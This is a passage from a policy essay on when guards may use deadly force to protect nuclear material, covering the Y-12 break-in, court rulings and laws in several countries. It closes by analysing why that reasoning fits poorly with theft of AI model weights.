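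On the day WSI fired Garland, the National Nuclear Security Administration gave B&W Y-12, the company that ran the plant, 30 days to show why it should keep its contract. According to the Arms Control Association, nuclear operations stopped until August 15 while the staff took refresher courses in security. At the hearing recorded in the House Committee on Armed Services' *Y-12 Intrusion* (2013), Deputy Energy Secretary Daniel Poneman said that the six top leaders at the two contractors had retired or lost their posts, and that five guards had been fired, demoted or suspended without pay. Michael Turner, who chaired the hearing, complained that as far as he could tell, only Garland had actually been fired.

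The government also put WSI under B&W's control, because with two separate contractors nobody had been in charge of security as a whole. In late September B&W announced that it would end WSI's contract, as Oak Ridge Today's *B&W Y-12 will terminate WSI Oak Ridge security contract* (2012) reported. By then, inspectors had found a copy of a written test for guards in a patrol vehicle, the day before some guards were due to take it. B&W had received an "excellent" rating for security the year before, which contributed to a $51 million incentive fee.

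Garland's union took his case to arbitration. He told the arbitrator that he had stopped the activists, detained them and called for backup, and that they were now in prison. He lost his final appeal in August 2014, according to Nuclear Security & Deterrence Monitor's *Fired Y-12 Guard Loses Final Appeal for Reinstatement* (2014). By then he was working at a state prison.

### Whether the activists were saboteurs

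Prosecutors first charged the three with damaging government property and with misdemeanor trespass. When the three refused to plead guilty, the government replaced the trespass charge with one under the Sabotage Act, which carries up to 20 years in prison. The act applies to someone who damages defense property "with intent to injure, interfere with, or obstruct the national defense". A jury convicted all three. The judge sentenced Rice to 35 months and each of the men to 62.

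On May 8, 2015, the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Sixth Circuit reversed the sabotage convictions by two votes to one in *USA v. Michael Walli* (2015). Judge Raymond Kethledge took "the national defense" to mean the country's capacity to wage war and defend against attack. The government therefore had to prove that the activists either wanted to impair that capacity or knew that they almost certainly would. Y-12 had shut down for 15 days, but prosecutors did not claim that this affected the size or effectiveness of the nuclear arsenal. Kethledge distinguished the activists' motive, which was the hope of disarmament, from their intent in hanging the banners, which was simply to protest. The court upheld the convictions for damaging property, but noted that the three had probably already served more time than the sentencing guidelines called for.

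The government argued, among other things, that the break-in had diverted the guards. Kethledge answered that responding to intruders is their job, and that the national defense would not have suffered even if the guards had shot the three on their way in. Judge Danny Boggs, dissenting, argued that if guards shot a group of infiltrators before they reached the machinery in an artillery-shell factory, most people would still say the infiltrators had intended to interfere with the national defense. He thought the jury could reasonably conclude that the activists wanted to obstruct the making of nuclear weapons, even if they had little chance of succeeding.

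The decision interprets a criminal statute, not the Energy Department's deadly force rule, which uses the word "sabotage" without defining it. The rule also protects the uranium itself, which paint on an outside wall does not reach. Still, the case suggests how hard it is for a guard to judge intent from what he sees. Three judges with a full trial record disagreed about whether these people had meant to commit sabotage, and a guard has to judge in the dark within a minute or so.

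### Missile silos and submarine bases

In 1984 Carl Kabat and other activists attacked the lid of a Minuteman missile silo with a rented jackhammer and damaged three radar devices. He testified that they had done everything they could to make the missile unusable. In 2002 military police found three nuns on the blast doors of another Minuteman silo, holding black bags that they thought might contain explosives. Appeals courts upheld sabotage convictions in both cases. The Sixth Circuit distinguished them from the Y-12 case because the silos had to be able to launch within 15 minutes of an order, so even a short disruption could have mattered.

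Timing may explain much of why nobody fired at the silo activists, who did commit sabotage. The Los Angeles Times' *Parish to Prison*, published in 1988, describes a group who hammered at a silo, cut the wires to its sensors and poured blood on the concrete. They had planned to stop after 15 minutes to reflect before their arrest, and then sat down and sang a hymn. Guards who arrive after the sabotage has ended can no longer prevent it, so force used at that point would only be punishment.

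The nuns with the black bags were a harder case. If the bags had held explosives, sabotage would still have been under way, and the Pentagon lists a nuclear missile among its examples of a vital asset, so a guard could have argued that firing was lawful. But the police presumably also saw that the three women were neither running nor fighting, and it was evidently possible to arrest them. Boggs doubted that anyone would have been so patient during a real launch. He expected that the protesters "would simply have been blown away".

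The Navy has had break-ins at both of its Trident submarine bases. In November 2009 five activists, two of them in their eighties, cut their way into the base at Bangor, Washington, and by their own account walked around for about four hours before Marines stopped them near the area where the Navy stores warheads. The activists said that the Marines handcuffed and hooded them and kept them on the ground. In April 2018 seven Catholic activists entered the base at Kings Bay, Georgia, at night and split up, and three of them reached the fencing around the weapons bunkers. They had perhaps an hour or two on the base before guards arrested all seven without firing. (British guards showed similar restraint in 1983, when women from the peace camp at Greenham Common danced on half-built missile silos.)

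The Marines at Bangor treated elderly pacifists far more roughly than Garland did. Some of the roughness was probably unnecessary, but the incident shows that guards can take complete control of a group without shooting anyone.

No guard is known to have shot a disarmament activist during a break-in at an American nuclear site. The evidence is indirect, since no official list of such encounters exists. But Plowshares activists publicize their actions and usually defend them in open court, so a shooting would have been very hard to hide. In *Walli*, both the majority and the dissent discussed guards shooting protesters only as a hypothetical.

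### Two people shot at guarded sites

Guards at other protected sites have killed intruders who were not protesters. On March 30, 2015, two people in a stolen SUV turned off a highway into the entrance of the National Security Agency at Fort Meade, Maryland, and did not obey police instructions to leave. According to the agency, the driver then accelerated towards a police vehicle blocking the road. Officers fired, killing one person and injuring the other.

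On January 28, 2019, a man drove past the gate of the Nevada National Security Site, where the government used to test nuclear weapons. Guards and sheriff's deputies chased him for about eight miles. Officials said he then got out, walked towards the officers with a cylindrical object in his hand and ignored their orders to stop. The officers shot and killed him.

In both cases officials claimed that officers had faced a danger to life. Nobody claimed to be protecting secrets, weapons or nuclear material, so neither shooting tested the property exceptions. The officials' accounts may be incomplete, and any officer would want to claim danger after a shooting. A sheriff's deputy can also cite danger to life, whereas the Energy Department's rule gives him no authority to shoot in defense of uranium.

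The two incidents suggest that protesters are at less risk than intruders in cars. A car can kill an officer within seconds, and a driver who is lost, drunk or fleeing the police may look just like an attacker. The activists came on foot, moved slowly and stayed where they were. They also wanted to be arrested, so they had good reason to cooperate.

### Restraint or luck

Guards at Y-12 may shoot to prevent theft or sabotage of the uranium. They saw neither during the break-in, and the three intruders survived and went to prison, which could be read as a success for the deadly force rule. *Security at Y-12 nun too good* (2012), a commentary on the break-in in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, claimed that Y-12's guards "are sanctioned to use deadly force on trespassers". That is wrong if it means that guards may shoot someone for trespass alone. The court and reporters called the area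 inside the fences a "lethal force zone", but neither that phrase nor a warning sign changes the grounds for shooting.

The trouble with this favorable reading is that most of the guards never saw the intruders, so they could not have judged them harmless. Friedman told Congress that sharpshooters at the plant had said that with a clear view of the trespassers "they might have taken them out", or tried to. If the cameras had worked and the guards had responded to the alarms, the three might well have died. Poneman thought a working system would have brought guards within one or two minutes of the first breach. They would have found three dimly visible people with backpacks cutting through the next fence towards hundreds of tons of bomb material.

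A guard who shot them at that point could have argued that the shooting was lawful because the Energy Department's clause covers attempts and he was stopping a theft before it reached the vault. But he would have had to show extreme necessity, and he could probably have stopped three people on foot with a floodlight and a shout. A sharpshooter who fired without warning as soon as he had a clear view would have found it very hard to justify the shooting.

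Members of Congress mostly drew a different lesson. Representative Joe Barton thanked Rice, who was in the audience, for exposing the plant's weaknesses and said of her Bible that "if she had been a terrorist, the Lord only knows what could have happened". The anthropologist Hugh Gusterson (2015) wrote that if an 82-year-old with a heart condition could do this, one should imagine what "a team of determined terrorists" could do. On this view Garland's judgment was dangerous even though it turned out to be correct, because thieves could bring along an elderly accomplice, carry a Bible and sing until the guard relaxed. Disguise is a realistic worry at Y-12. The department's inspectors reported in 2005 that 16 foreign construction workers with false papers had gotten onto the site on several occasions.

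Both readings leave something out. The activists reached a wall but not the uranium, and Poneman told Congress that many more layers of protection lay between the fences and the material. Thieves posing as pacifists would eventually have had to attack a door, which would have set them apart from most pacifists. Supervisors also considered that the three might not be alone, so they locked down the Protected Area and searched it for others. A disguise would have caused some minutes of confusion, which would have helped thieves a great deal but not gotten them into a vault.

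Detection was the more serious failure, because a rule on deadly force cannot stop thieves whom nobody has noticed. A capable team crossing the fences that night would have reached the building unopposed while officers silenced alarms, whatever the rule allowed them to do afterwards. The critics in Congress were therefore right about the plant, but the break-in gives them little reason to want guards to shoot sooner.

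### What guards look for

American military and security instructors often teach that a person poses a deadly threat when they have the capability, opportunity and intent to cause death or serious injury. By this test, the activists Garland faced were clearly not a deadly threat. Their hammers could have hurt him, and they were close enough to use them, but they showed no intent to harm him and were offering him bread. Because the test is about danger to people, a guard facing theft or sabotage has to ask slightly different questions, such as whether the intruders have the tools to get in, how close they are to the material, and whether they are heading for it.

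Tools are poor evidence of intent, since thieves and protesters both need to cut fences. Behavior is better evidence. Protesters tend to make noise, leave messages and wait, while thieves have reason to keep quiet and leave quickly. Local experience also helps. At annual protests outside Y-12, a few people step over a blue line marking federal property to get arrested (Fox News, 2014), so a guard there could easily recognize such protesters. Garland said he knew what was happening as soon as he arrived. But a guard who has met many harmless protesters may stop checking whether the next intruder is dangerous.

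Training at Y-12 did not prepare guards well for demonstrators. Garland said he had learned how to handle them at other sites, but never at Y-12. In 2005 inspectors found that guards at the Oak Ridge sites were spending about 40 percent less time on combat refresher training than their training plan required, and were signing attendance sheets for training they had not received. A guard with little practice is likely to miss a real attack or panic at a false one.

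Shooting a protester by mistake is irreversible, but a guard who holds his fire can usually keep the intruders at gunpoint while he finds out who they are. He then only has to consider how much the delay might help real thieves.

Whether a guard should shoot depends heavily on where the intruders are, as some invented numbers illustrate. Suppose that one group in a thousand outside the wall is a disguised gang, and that holding a group for five minutes instead of shooting raises a gang's chance of getting away with enough uranium by one percentage point. With Bunn's 28 percent chance that a capable group then sets off a bomb, and 100,000 deaths if it does, the delay adds 0.28 expected deaths. Shooting the group would kill three people who are almost certainly harmless. Now suppose the guard finds three strangers inside the vault holding a container. If the chance that they are a gang is one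 in ten, and delay would give a gang an even chance of escaping, waiting adds 1,400 expected deaths.

The figures are guesses, but the ratio between them is so large that the conclusion doesn't depend on their accuracy. A guard at the outer fences should be very slow to shoot, while a guard at the vault may have to shoot quickly. The "extreme necessity" condition in part 1047 should produce the same result.

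False alarms affect this balance too. Each one takes only a few minutes of a guard's time, but after thousands of them the guards at Y-12 came to assume that a squirrel or other animal had set off the alarm. After the break-in, the plant repaired its cameras and greatly reduced the number of alarms. These changes make protesters safer as well as protecting the uranium, because a guard who gets an early and reliable warning has more time to shout, block a path and see who is there.

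The penalties for mistakes may push guards toward using force. Garland was fired, and his union could not get his job back. No guard has yet faced a court for shooting a protester at a nuclear site, so the only example other guards have is a man punished for being too relaxed. His employer had a fair complaint about the backpacks and the unguarded pistol, but other guards may remember only that he kept his gun in its holster and was fired.

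## Armed protection of nuclear material in Britain and other countries

Britain stores about 140 tonnes of civil plutonium, more than any other country, and keeps most of it at Sellafield in northwest England. Armed police guard it, but they have no equivalent of the U.S. Energy Department's rule, which lists the material that guards may use deadly force to protect. A British officer who shoots a thief has to justify it by the danger to somebody's life, as in any other police shooting.

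### The Civil Nuclear Constabulary

The Civil Nuclear Constabulary is the police force for Britain's civil nuclear sites. The companies that run the sites pay most of its costs. Parliament created the force in the *Energy Act 2004*, and in April 2005 it replaced the Atomic Energy Authority's own constables. Parliament had allowed those constables to carry guns in 1976, when fear of nuclear theft was also growing in the United States.

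The force had over 1,800 officers and staff at the end of March 2026, according to the Civil Nuclear Police Authority's *Annual Report and Accounts 2025/26* (2026). Five months earlier it had 1,413 officers and 391 civilian staff, according to its response to an information request (Civil Nuclear Constabulary, 2025). Most of the officers are authorized to carry firearms, unlike ordinary British constables. The police inspectorate, HMICFRS, earlier counted more than 1,060 firearms officers, which made the constabulary the fourth-largest armed police force in the country.

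Section 56 of the 2004 act gives the constabulary's officers the powers of a constable on licensed civil nuclear sites and within five kilometers of them. They have the same powers anywhere in Great Britain where they think it expedient to protect nuclear material in transit, or to pursue someone they reasonably believe has taken or interfered with the material they guard, or has tried to. The constabulary's stated mission also includes recovering stolen material. Section 56 gives officers no special power to shoot.

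Some officers travel with shipments. In 2025–26 the force's escort group guarded nuclear material carried by sea from France to Japan. The British-flagged ships that make these voyages carry naval guns. Section 56 extends only to the edge of British territorial waters, so on the high seas the officers' authority depends on the law of the ship's flag state and on arrangements between the governments involved.

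The *Energy Act 2023* let the Civil Nuclear Constabulary protect other "places, persons or materials", with the Secretary of State's consent. Since April 2025 the constabulary has guarded four non-nuclear energy sites, at St Fergus and Garlogie in Scotland and Easington and Bacton in England. It also provides armed protection on British-flagged cross-Channel ferries, according to its *Annual Business Plan 2026/27* (2026).

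At the energy sites, its mission is to prevent "risk to life or serious disruption to essential services". Only a risk to life could justify a fatal shot. If a man is about to blow up a gas terminal with workers inside, an officer may shoot him. If he is closing a valve that would leave a city without heating in January, some people may die of cold, but an officer would find it much harder to argue that only shooting him could have saved them. The Pentagon's rule on critical infrastructure differs because the President decides beforehand that damage to the system would endanger life.

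### The weapons sites

The Civil Nuclear Constabulary's jurisdiction excludes nuclear sites that the government has designated as used wholly or mainly for defense. The Ministry of Defence Police, a separate armed force of civilian constables, guards the factories at Aldermaston and Burghfield where Britain makes its warheads. Its officers and Royal Marines both guard the submarine base on the Clyde, where the navy keeps the warheads. The two police forces are easy to confuse, especially since over 100 Ministry of Defence officers moved to the constabulary when it took over the four energy sites.

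In peacetime Britain, marines and soldiers are subject to the same general law on force as everyone else. The card that guides armed sentries has no separate entry for warheads. It allows sentries to fire only at someone who is committing, or about to commit, an act likely to endanger life, and only if there is no other way to prevent the danger.

### Reasonable force and absolute necessity

Section 3 of the Criminal Law Act 1967 allows anyone in England and Wales to use "such force as is reasonable in the circumstances in the prevention of crime", or in making a lawful arrest. (Officers in Scotland rely on Scottish common law.) Theft is a crime, so the section's wording alone might allow a constable to shoot a thief if a jury thought it reasonable. The section does not list the property that force may protect, and it does not mention imminence.

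In a Northern Irish case that reached the House of Lords in 1976, a soldier had shot dead an unarmed man who ran when told to halt. Lord Diplock thought the jury should ask whether a reasonable man could believe that the risk to others if the suspect escaped justified the risk to him from being shot at. This test closely resembles the weighing of risks in the mass-casualty argument, and it includes harm that might come much later.

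The European Convention on Human Rights is stricter. Article 2 allows the state to take life only through force that is "no more than absolutely necessary" to defend someone from unlawful violence, to make a lawful arrest or prevent a detainee's escape, or to lawfully put down a riot or insurrection. Protecting property is not one of these purposes. Britain accepted the convention in the 1950s, but its public authorities became bound by it in domestic law only when the Human Rights Act took effect in October 2000.

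The leading case, *McCann v. United Kingdom* (1995), concerned an operation in Gibraltar in March 1988 in which Special Air Service soldiers shot dead three members of the Irish Republican Army. The soldiers' superiors had told them that the three had parked a car bomb and could set it off by remote control, but the three were unarmed and carried no detonator, and there was no bomb in the car. The European Court of Human Rights accepted that the soldiers honestly believed, for good reasons, that they had to fire to save lives, so the shooting itself did not violate Article 2. It nevertheless ruled against Britain, by ten votes to nine, because of how the authorities had planned the operation. The authorities could have stopped the suspects at the border, and they had passed on guesses about the bomb as certainties.

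The court also limits shooting at fleeing thieves much as the U.S. Supreme Court did in *Garner*. In *Nachova v. Bulgaria* (2005) it held that police may not shoot a fugitive who threatens nobody and is not suspected of a violent offense, even if he will otherwise escape. France lost a similar case, *Toubache v. France* (2018), after a gendarme fired at a car carrying fleeing thieves and killed a passenger. The suspected crimes were against property, and the gendarmes were no longer in danger when he fired.

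### How an officer could lawfully shoot a plutonium thief

Suppose a man runs out of a store at Sellafield with three kilograms of plutonium, about half of what the Nagasaki bomb contained. If he shoots at the police, they may shoot back, whatever he is carrying. If he is unarmed, an officer who shoots him must say something to the effect that the man was taking material that could kill thousands of people, that he was plainly working with others, and that the police might never have found the material again once he reached the van outside. In the terms of Article 2, the argument is that the officer was defending people from unlawful violence.

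The weak point in this justification is that any violence would come some time after the theft. In Gibraltar the soldiers feared that the suspects could set off a bomb within seconds by pressing a button, but a lump of plutonium metal cannot be detonated that way. The officer would reply that the theft was the last moment at which anyone could be sure of preventing the deaths. *McCann* doesn't settle whether a court would accept that argument. It probably would if the evidence pointed to a group able to use the material in an attack, and probably would not if the thief were a cleaner carrying 50 grams.

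Two features of the British arrangements make it harder to show that a shot was absolutely necessary. First, police can pursue a thief anywhere in the country, so if he is known and on foot, they could still recover the material. Second, the constabulary bought a new model of stun gun, the Taser 10, in 2025–26, and an officer who had one in his hand and a thief within range would have to explain why he used his rifle.

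*McCann* also applies to the people who brief the officers. An officer at Sellafield cannot work out for himself what a container could do, so he relies on what his superiors tell him. If they truthfully tell him that a certain store holds enough material for several bombs, his belief that lives are at stake has a sound basis. If they wrongly tell him that every container on the site holds bomb material, they repeat the mistake the authorities made in Gibraltar, and the state may be liable even though the officer is not. A good briefing serves some of the same purpose as the American list of categories, but it leaves the judgment to the officer.

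Ordinary police in England and Wales very rarely shoot anyone. The Home Office's *Police use of firearms statistics, April 2024 to March 2025* counted 17,249 armed operations. Voice Newspapers reported that officers fired at people in four incidents that year. The figures exclude the Civil Nuclear Constabulary, but its officers train to the same national standards.

### Greenham Common

In November 1983 a British minister had to say publicly whether guards might shoot protesters. The first American cruise missiles were about to arrive at Greenham Common, an air base west of London, and women from the peace camp outside kept cutting their way in. That July the Ministry of Defence Police had charged seven intruders with criminal damage.

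On November 1 a Labour member, Roland Boyes, asked Defence Secretary Michael Heseltine to promise that nobody would fire at the protesters, even if they reached the bunkers. "I shall categorically give no such assurance," Heseltine replied, according to Hansard (1983), the record of Parliament's debates. He said every government had had an absolute duty to defend the country's nuclear weapons and bases. Denzil Davies, speaking for the opposition, said people would be anxious about the implication that the government was prepared to shoot demonstrators. Heseltine answered that Labour governments had followed precisely the same policy.

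According to NZPA's *Protesters may be shot*, a news agency report from that week, he added on television that guards could not tell a peace protester from a terrorist dressed as one, and that people could be at risk in extreme circumstances. John Silkin, Labour's defense spokesman, called it "hysteria" to talk of shooting women without knowing whether they were dangerous. Bruce Kent of the Campaign for Nuclear Disarmament called the government's position "brutal and shocking".

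Three days after the exchange, Heseltine gave Boyes a more careful written answer, also in Hansard. He said servicemen would open fire only as a last resort, in accordance with the law and with the minimum force necessary "to protect life and vital installations". A minister's answer does not change the law, and Heseltine made this one subject to the law, then mainly section 3, so the words "vital installations" did not create an exception for property. A guard in 1983 could have argued that shooting to save a missile was reasonable in itself. Since 2000 he would also have had to meet Article 2, so today he would need to argue that people would die if the intruder reached the missile.

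According to Hansard, Heseltine told Boyes on November 7 that the policy was to apprehend all intruders and that guards would handle them under British law. The missiles arrived a week later, and women went on breaking in. No guard is known to have shot any of them before the last missiles left in 1991. British guards thus behaved much like American guards, although only the Americans had a clear exception allowing deadly force to protect property.

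### France

France posts platoons of gendarmes, who are soldiers with police duties, at its nuclear power plants, and the electricity company pays for them. Some other sites, including the reprocessing plant at La Hague, have armed guards of their own.

An ordinary French citizen may use force to stop an offense against property, but the penal code expressly excludes intentional killing. Gendarmes and police have wider powers under a 2017 law, which lets them fire on any of five grounds when doing so is absolutely necessary and strictly proportionate. Most of the grounds concern attacks on people, but one lets them fire, after two shouted warnings, if they cannot otherwise defend "the places they occupy". A gendarme defending a plutonium store against intruders could rely on this ground. It applies much less well to shooting a thief who is already running away, because the gendarme still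 holds the store.

The French rule for military nuclear sites goes further than anything in the American rules. Under the defense code, a serviceman who has given warnings may use whatever armed force is absolutely necessary to prevent or interrupt any intrusion into a "highly sensitive defense zone", even if the intruder is not stealing or sabotaging anything. These zones contain military property whose loss or destruction would risk very serious harm to the population or threaten the vital interests of national defense. The Pentagon no longer accepts a threat to national defense as a sufficient justification on its own. France is also bound by Article 2 of the European Convention on Human Rights, so a serviceman who shot a lost hiker in such a zone could comply with the wording of the code and still put France in breach of the convention.

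French guards have often dealt with protesters. In 2003, Greenpeace activists stopped a truck carrying plutonium in the middle of Chalon-sur-Saône, and in July 2013, 29 others got into the Tricastin power plant. The authorities arrested them without shooting anyone.

### Japan

Private guards at Japanese nuclear plants have no guns, because Japanese law doesn't let security companies arm their staff. Since the attacks of September 11, 2001, police units with submachine guns have protected the plants, and the coast guard patrols the sea beside them. When Japan shipped more than a ton of plutonium home from France in 1992, it sent a large coast guard cutter to escort the freighter for the whole voyage.

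Japan's Police Duties Execution Act of 1948 allows an officer to injure someone with a weapon in self-defense or in an emergency that the penal code recognizes. The officer may also do so if the person resists or tries to escape, there is good reason to suspect him of a "heinous" crime with a maximum sentence of at least three years, and nothing else will stop him. Ordinary theft carries up to ten years, so stealing plutonium would meet the sentence requirement. The dispute would be over whether it is "heinous", which is roughly the Energy Department's question of whether it is a "dangerous felony". Japanese self-defense law also protects a person's "rights" in general, including property, but the response must not be excessive.

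### Canada

Canada's nuclear plants relied on unarmed guards and the local police until October 2001, when the regulator ordered them to provide an armed response. Federal regulations now require high-security sites to keep their own armed force on site at all times. Members of these forces usually work for the company that runs the site, as they do at American weapons plants.

Canada's Criminal Code has no exception for nuclear material in its rules on deadly force. Someone enforcing the law may use force likely to kill only if he reasonably believes it necessary to protect himself or others in his care from death or grievous bodily harm. A peace officer may also use such force against a suspect who is fleeing a lawful arrest, if he reasonably believes it necessary to protect any person from "imminent or future" death or grievous harm and no less violent means would prevent the escape. Because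 the clause covers future harm, an officer chasing a plutonium thief doesn't have to argue that a bomb two years away is imminent. He still needs grounds to believe that this thief's escape would endanger lives, and a company guard can use the clause only if the law makes him a peace officer or he is assisting one.

| Country and place | Who is armed | When they may shoot a thief or intruder who has threatened nobody |
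|---|---|---|
| Britain, civil sites and shipments | Civil Nuclear Constabulary | Only if absolutely necessary to protect life |
| Britain, weapons sites | Ministry of Defence Police, Royal Marines | The same |
| France, power plants | Gendarmes | After two warnings, if they cannot otherwise hold the place they occupy |
| France, highly sensitive military zones | Servicemen | After warnings, if absolutely necessary to stop an intrusion |
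| Japan | Police units | If he resists or flees after a "heinous" crime and nothing else will stop him |
| Canada | Site response forces | If he is fleeing arrest and his escape threatens "imminent or future" death (peace officers) |
| United States, Energy Department | Federal and contractor guards | In extreme necessity, to protect nuclear weapons, or nuclear material where Category II or more is present |

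### The international instruments

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations body for nuclear energy, publishes recommendations on guarding nuclear material in INFCIRC/225, whose fifth revision dates from 2011. These are not binding by themselves, but supplier countries often include them in the agreements under which they sell nuclear material. The recommendations call for guards around the clock and a response force able to stop a theft of the most sensitive material. They also encourage governments to arm the guards as far as national law allows, and to compensate with other measures where it does not.

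The IAEA's table of categories resembles the Energy Department's but is simpler because it ignores chemical form. Its Category II for plutonium starts at 500 grams, while the Energy Department's starts at 400 grams for metal. A store holding only a 450-gram piece of plutonium metal would therefore be Category III under the IAEA's table but Category II under the Energy Department's, and an American guard could shoot to protect it. The IAEA uses its categories to decide how many fences, locks and guards a site needs, and leaves each country to decide when guards may shoot.

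The binding Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material originally dealt mainly with international shipments. An amendment that took effect in May 2016 also requires member states to protect material in use, storage and transport within their borders, and to protect nuclear facilities from sabotage. Member states must make the theft of nuclear material a crime, with penalties that reflect its gravity, and must cooperate in recovering stolen material. The convention therefore supports the American view that stealing nuclear material is different from other theft, but it applies that view to criminal penalties and does not authorize guards to kill.

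The principles on firearms that a United Nations congress adopted in Havana in 1990 come closest to addressing the question. Under principle 9, officers may fire at people only in self-defense or the defense of others against an imminent threat of death or serious injury, to prevent "a particularly serious crime involving grave threat to life", or to arrest or prevent the escape of someone who presents such a danger. Even then, they may fire only if less extreme means would not be enough, and they may kill intentionally only when it is "strictly unavoidable in order to protect life".

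The Energy Department could argue that stealing plutonium is such a crime. Like its footnote on fleeing thieves, this argument is more convincing for a gang than for a man with 50 grams. The principles are not binding either, but the European Court cited them in *McCann*.

### Whether guards need a property exception

Britain protects the world's largest stock of civil plutonium without a property exception, and in 2025–26 the regulator graded all of the constabulary's yearly demonstration exercises "adequate". This is some, but not strong, evidence that armed protection can work without such an exception. No armed gang has ever tried to rob Sellafield, and exercises can't show whether an officer would hesitate too long when facing an unarmed thief.

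An exception that allows deadly force to protect nuclear material changes little for the thefts people fear most. A gang that attacks a plutonium store will almost certainly be armed, and guards in all these countries may shoot its members to protect themselves and their colleagues. An unarmed insider who hands bomb material to a waiting group is a harder case, but a well-briefed British or Canadian officer could probably justify firing at him too. The exception matters when a thief has threatened nobody and has no apparent connection to anyone who could use the material. An American guard may then fire to protect the material, while a British officer should probably chase the thief instead.

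The American list does spare the guard from justifying to a jury his estimate of a remote danger. Even so, Canada's wording looks like the better compromise, because it does not require the danger to be imminent but still requires the officer to consider whether this particular escape is likely to cause deaths.

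## Why the reasoning for physical theft fits copied model weights poorly

The rules in Britain, Canada, France, Japan and the United States differ on when a guard may shoot a plutonium thief, but in every country the thief has to carry the plutonium away. Someone who steals the weights of an AI model makes a copy, often from a computer far from the building that holds the original. Suppose that the stolen model could help its new owner kill as many people as a bomb's worth of plutonium could. (Whether any model is that dangerous, and whether weights meet the legal definitions, are separate questions.) Even then, the case for shooting the thief depends on several facts about the theft:

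- The thief is within the guard's reach.
- The object leaves with him.
- Stopping him keeps it out of other people's hands.
- The guard can tell what he is carrying.
- If he gets away, taking the object back undoes the theft.

All of these are usually true of a man running from a vault with a container of plutonium, but for copied model weights some are false and others are true only briefly.

### Thirty-eight ways to steal a model

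RAND (2024), an American policy research organization, interviewed 32 experts from government, AI companies and the security industry, and listed 38 ways to steal a model's weights, in nine categories. It included a method if it found evidence of a real attack using it, if several experts vouched for such an attack, or if most of those who commented thought one likely. RAND did not discuss when guards may shoot, so the last column is an inference from its list.

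| Category | Methods | Example | Would a guard at the site meet the thief? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running unauthorized code | 4 | Attacking software that nobody has updated | No |
| Compromising credentials | 4 | Tricking an employee out of a password | No |
| Undermining the access control system | 4 | A hidden backdoor in the login software | No |
| Bypassing the main security system | 3 | Copying a less secure duplicate of the weights | No |
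| Attacks specific to AI | 5 | Training another model to imitate this one | No |
| Unusual access to data or networks | 3 | Wiretapping | Rarely |
| Supply chain attacks | 3 | Getting in through a vendor | Rarely |
| Human intelligence | 5 | Bribing an employee | Sometimes |
| Unauthorized physical access | 7 | Armed break-in | Often |

Even some of the seven physical methods never bring a guard face to face with someone carrying the weights. One is reaching a device outside the building, such as a laptop in an employee's home. Another is planting a device inside it. RAND mentions a $180 USB cable that gives an attacker full remote control of a computer. The intruder who plants it leaves without the weights, and somebody else copies them later, so a guard who caught him would be stopping preparations for a theft. An armed break-in is the method most like a raid on a plutonium vault, but guards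 don't need a property exception to shoot armed robbers.

The number of methods in a category doesn't show how often thieves would use them. RAND's experts disagreed much more about break-ins and spies than about ordinary hacking. But they generally agreed that insiders are a significant risk, and a guard is more likely to meet an insider than any other kind of thief.

RAND also defined five security levels, each describing the defenses needed against attackers of a certain strength. Level 1 is roughly the protection an average technology company already has. Level 3 has to withstand a range of attackers, including hackers, disgruntled employees and terrorists. Level 5 has to withstand governments' best-funded operations, which are rare and designed by specialists for one target. In most of its analysis of governments, RAND assumes that they would try to take the weights secretly, so even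 the most dangerous attackers would want to avoid a gunfight.

A thief can also get much of a model's value without touching the weights, by asking it questions and training a cheaper model on the answers. According to *The classified frontier*, an April 2026 essay in the newsletter Exponential View, the AI company Anthropic caught three Chinese developers that had generated over 16 million conversations with its Claude models to do this. The developers used accounts, as customers do, so no guard could have confronted them.

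A theft of weights may also go unnoticed for a long time. RAND wrote that most advanced groups that break into networks stay there for years before anyone discovers them. An inventory at a plutonium plant can eventually show that material is missing, but an inventory of weights would show nothing missing after a theft, because the original is still there.

### How long the copying takes

According to RAND, frontier models need terabytes of storage. Sending one terabyte takes about 13 minutes over a connection that carries 10 gigabits per second, and about 22 hours at 100 megabits per second. A terabyte also fits on a pocket-sized drive, and even on some phones. Copying it takes about 17 minutes to a drive that writes one gigabyte per second, and nearly three hours to one that writes a tenth as fast.

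Thirteen minutes would be long enough for guards to reach a server room. Energy Department officials thought guards could have reached the activists at Y-12 in one or two minutes if the alarms had been working. But anyone who notices the transfer can stop it by cutting the connection, which is faster than sending a guard and kills nobody. This usually works even if the thief is at a keyboard inside the building. Shooting someone to stop a transfer over a network would therefore almost never be necessary.

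A large file also helps the defenders somewhat. If a developer limits traffic leaving the machines that hold the weights to one megabit per second, copying them takes about 93 days. The limit would still allow about 20,000 words of text per second. A thief could store each weight with less precision, which might shrink the file to a quarter of its size and make the model somewhat worse. The copy would still take more than three weeks, giving somebody a fair chance of noticing. RAND expected models to keep growing, which would help the defenders further.

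### What a guard achieves by stopping one copy

A guard who recovers a stolen container of plutonium has undone the theft. Recovering a stolen drive of model weights undoes the theft only if nobody has copied the drive, and a thief with a laptop in his car might need 17 minutes to copy it. Police who arrest him the next morning may find the drive and the laptop and still not know how many copies exist. Recapturing a hijacked truck of nuclear material is worthwhile even days later, but the chance to recover weights before they are copied may last less than an hour.

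RAND counted at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time had leaked irreversibly, citing news reports about a Meta model in 2023 and a model from the French company Mistral in early 2024. Both companies had already given their models to outsiders, so guards at their own offices could not have prevented either leak.

Stopping the thief also doesn't stop others from building an equally good model. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) reports that between 2012 and 2023 the computing power needed for a language model to reach a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months. At that rate, a developer could match a given model two years later with an eighth of the computing power. Shooting the thief would mostly delay others from getting a model that good. A delay of a year or two might be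 very valuable if governments used it to prepare, but guards can keep plutonium out of circulation for as long as it stays in the vault.

### A drive at the exit

An employee walks towards the exit of a data center with a drive in his jacket. The drive may hold model weights, family photographs, or an encrypted file that nobody can read without a key. A guard orders him to stop, and he starts to run.

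A guard cannot tell whether a fleeing man's drive holds model weights or something else. A metal detector can find the drive but can't show what is on it, and the guard can't check its contents while the man is running away. Plutonium is easier to identify because it gives off radiation that detectors at an exit can pick up, and few other things leave a plutonium vault in heavy containers.

Suppose there is a 1 in 100 chance that the drive holds the weights, a 1 in 10 chance that the employee could read them if it does, and a 1 in 2 chance that no other copy has already gotten out. Multiplying these gives a 1 in 2,000 chance that stopping him keeps the model out of other people's hands. In the earlier example of a plutonium thief and a bomb that kills 100,000 people, holding fire led to 140 expected deaths. If stolen weights were exactly as dangerous, holding fire here would lead to 0.07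 expected deaths (140 divided by 2,000), far fewer than the one death from shooting him.

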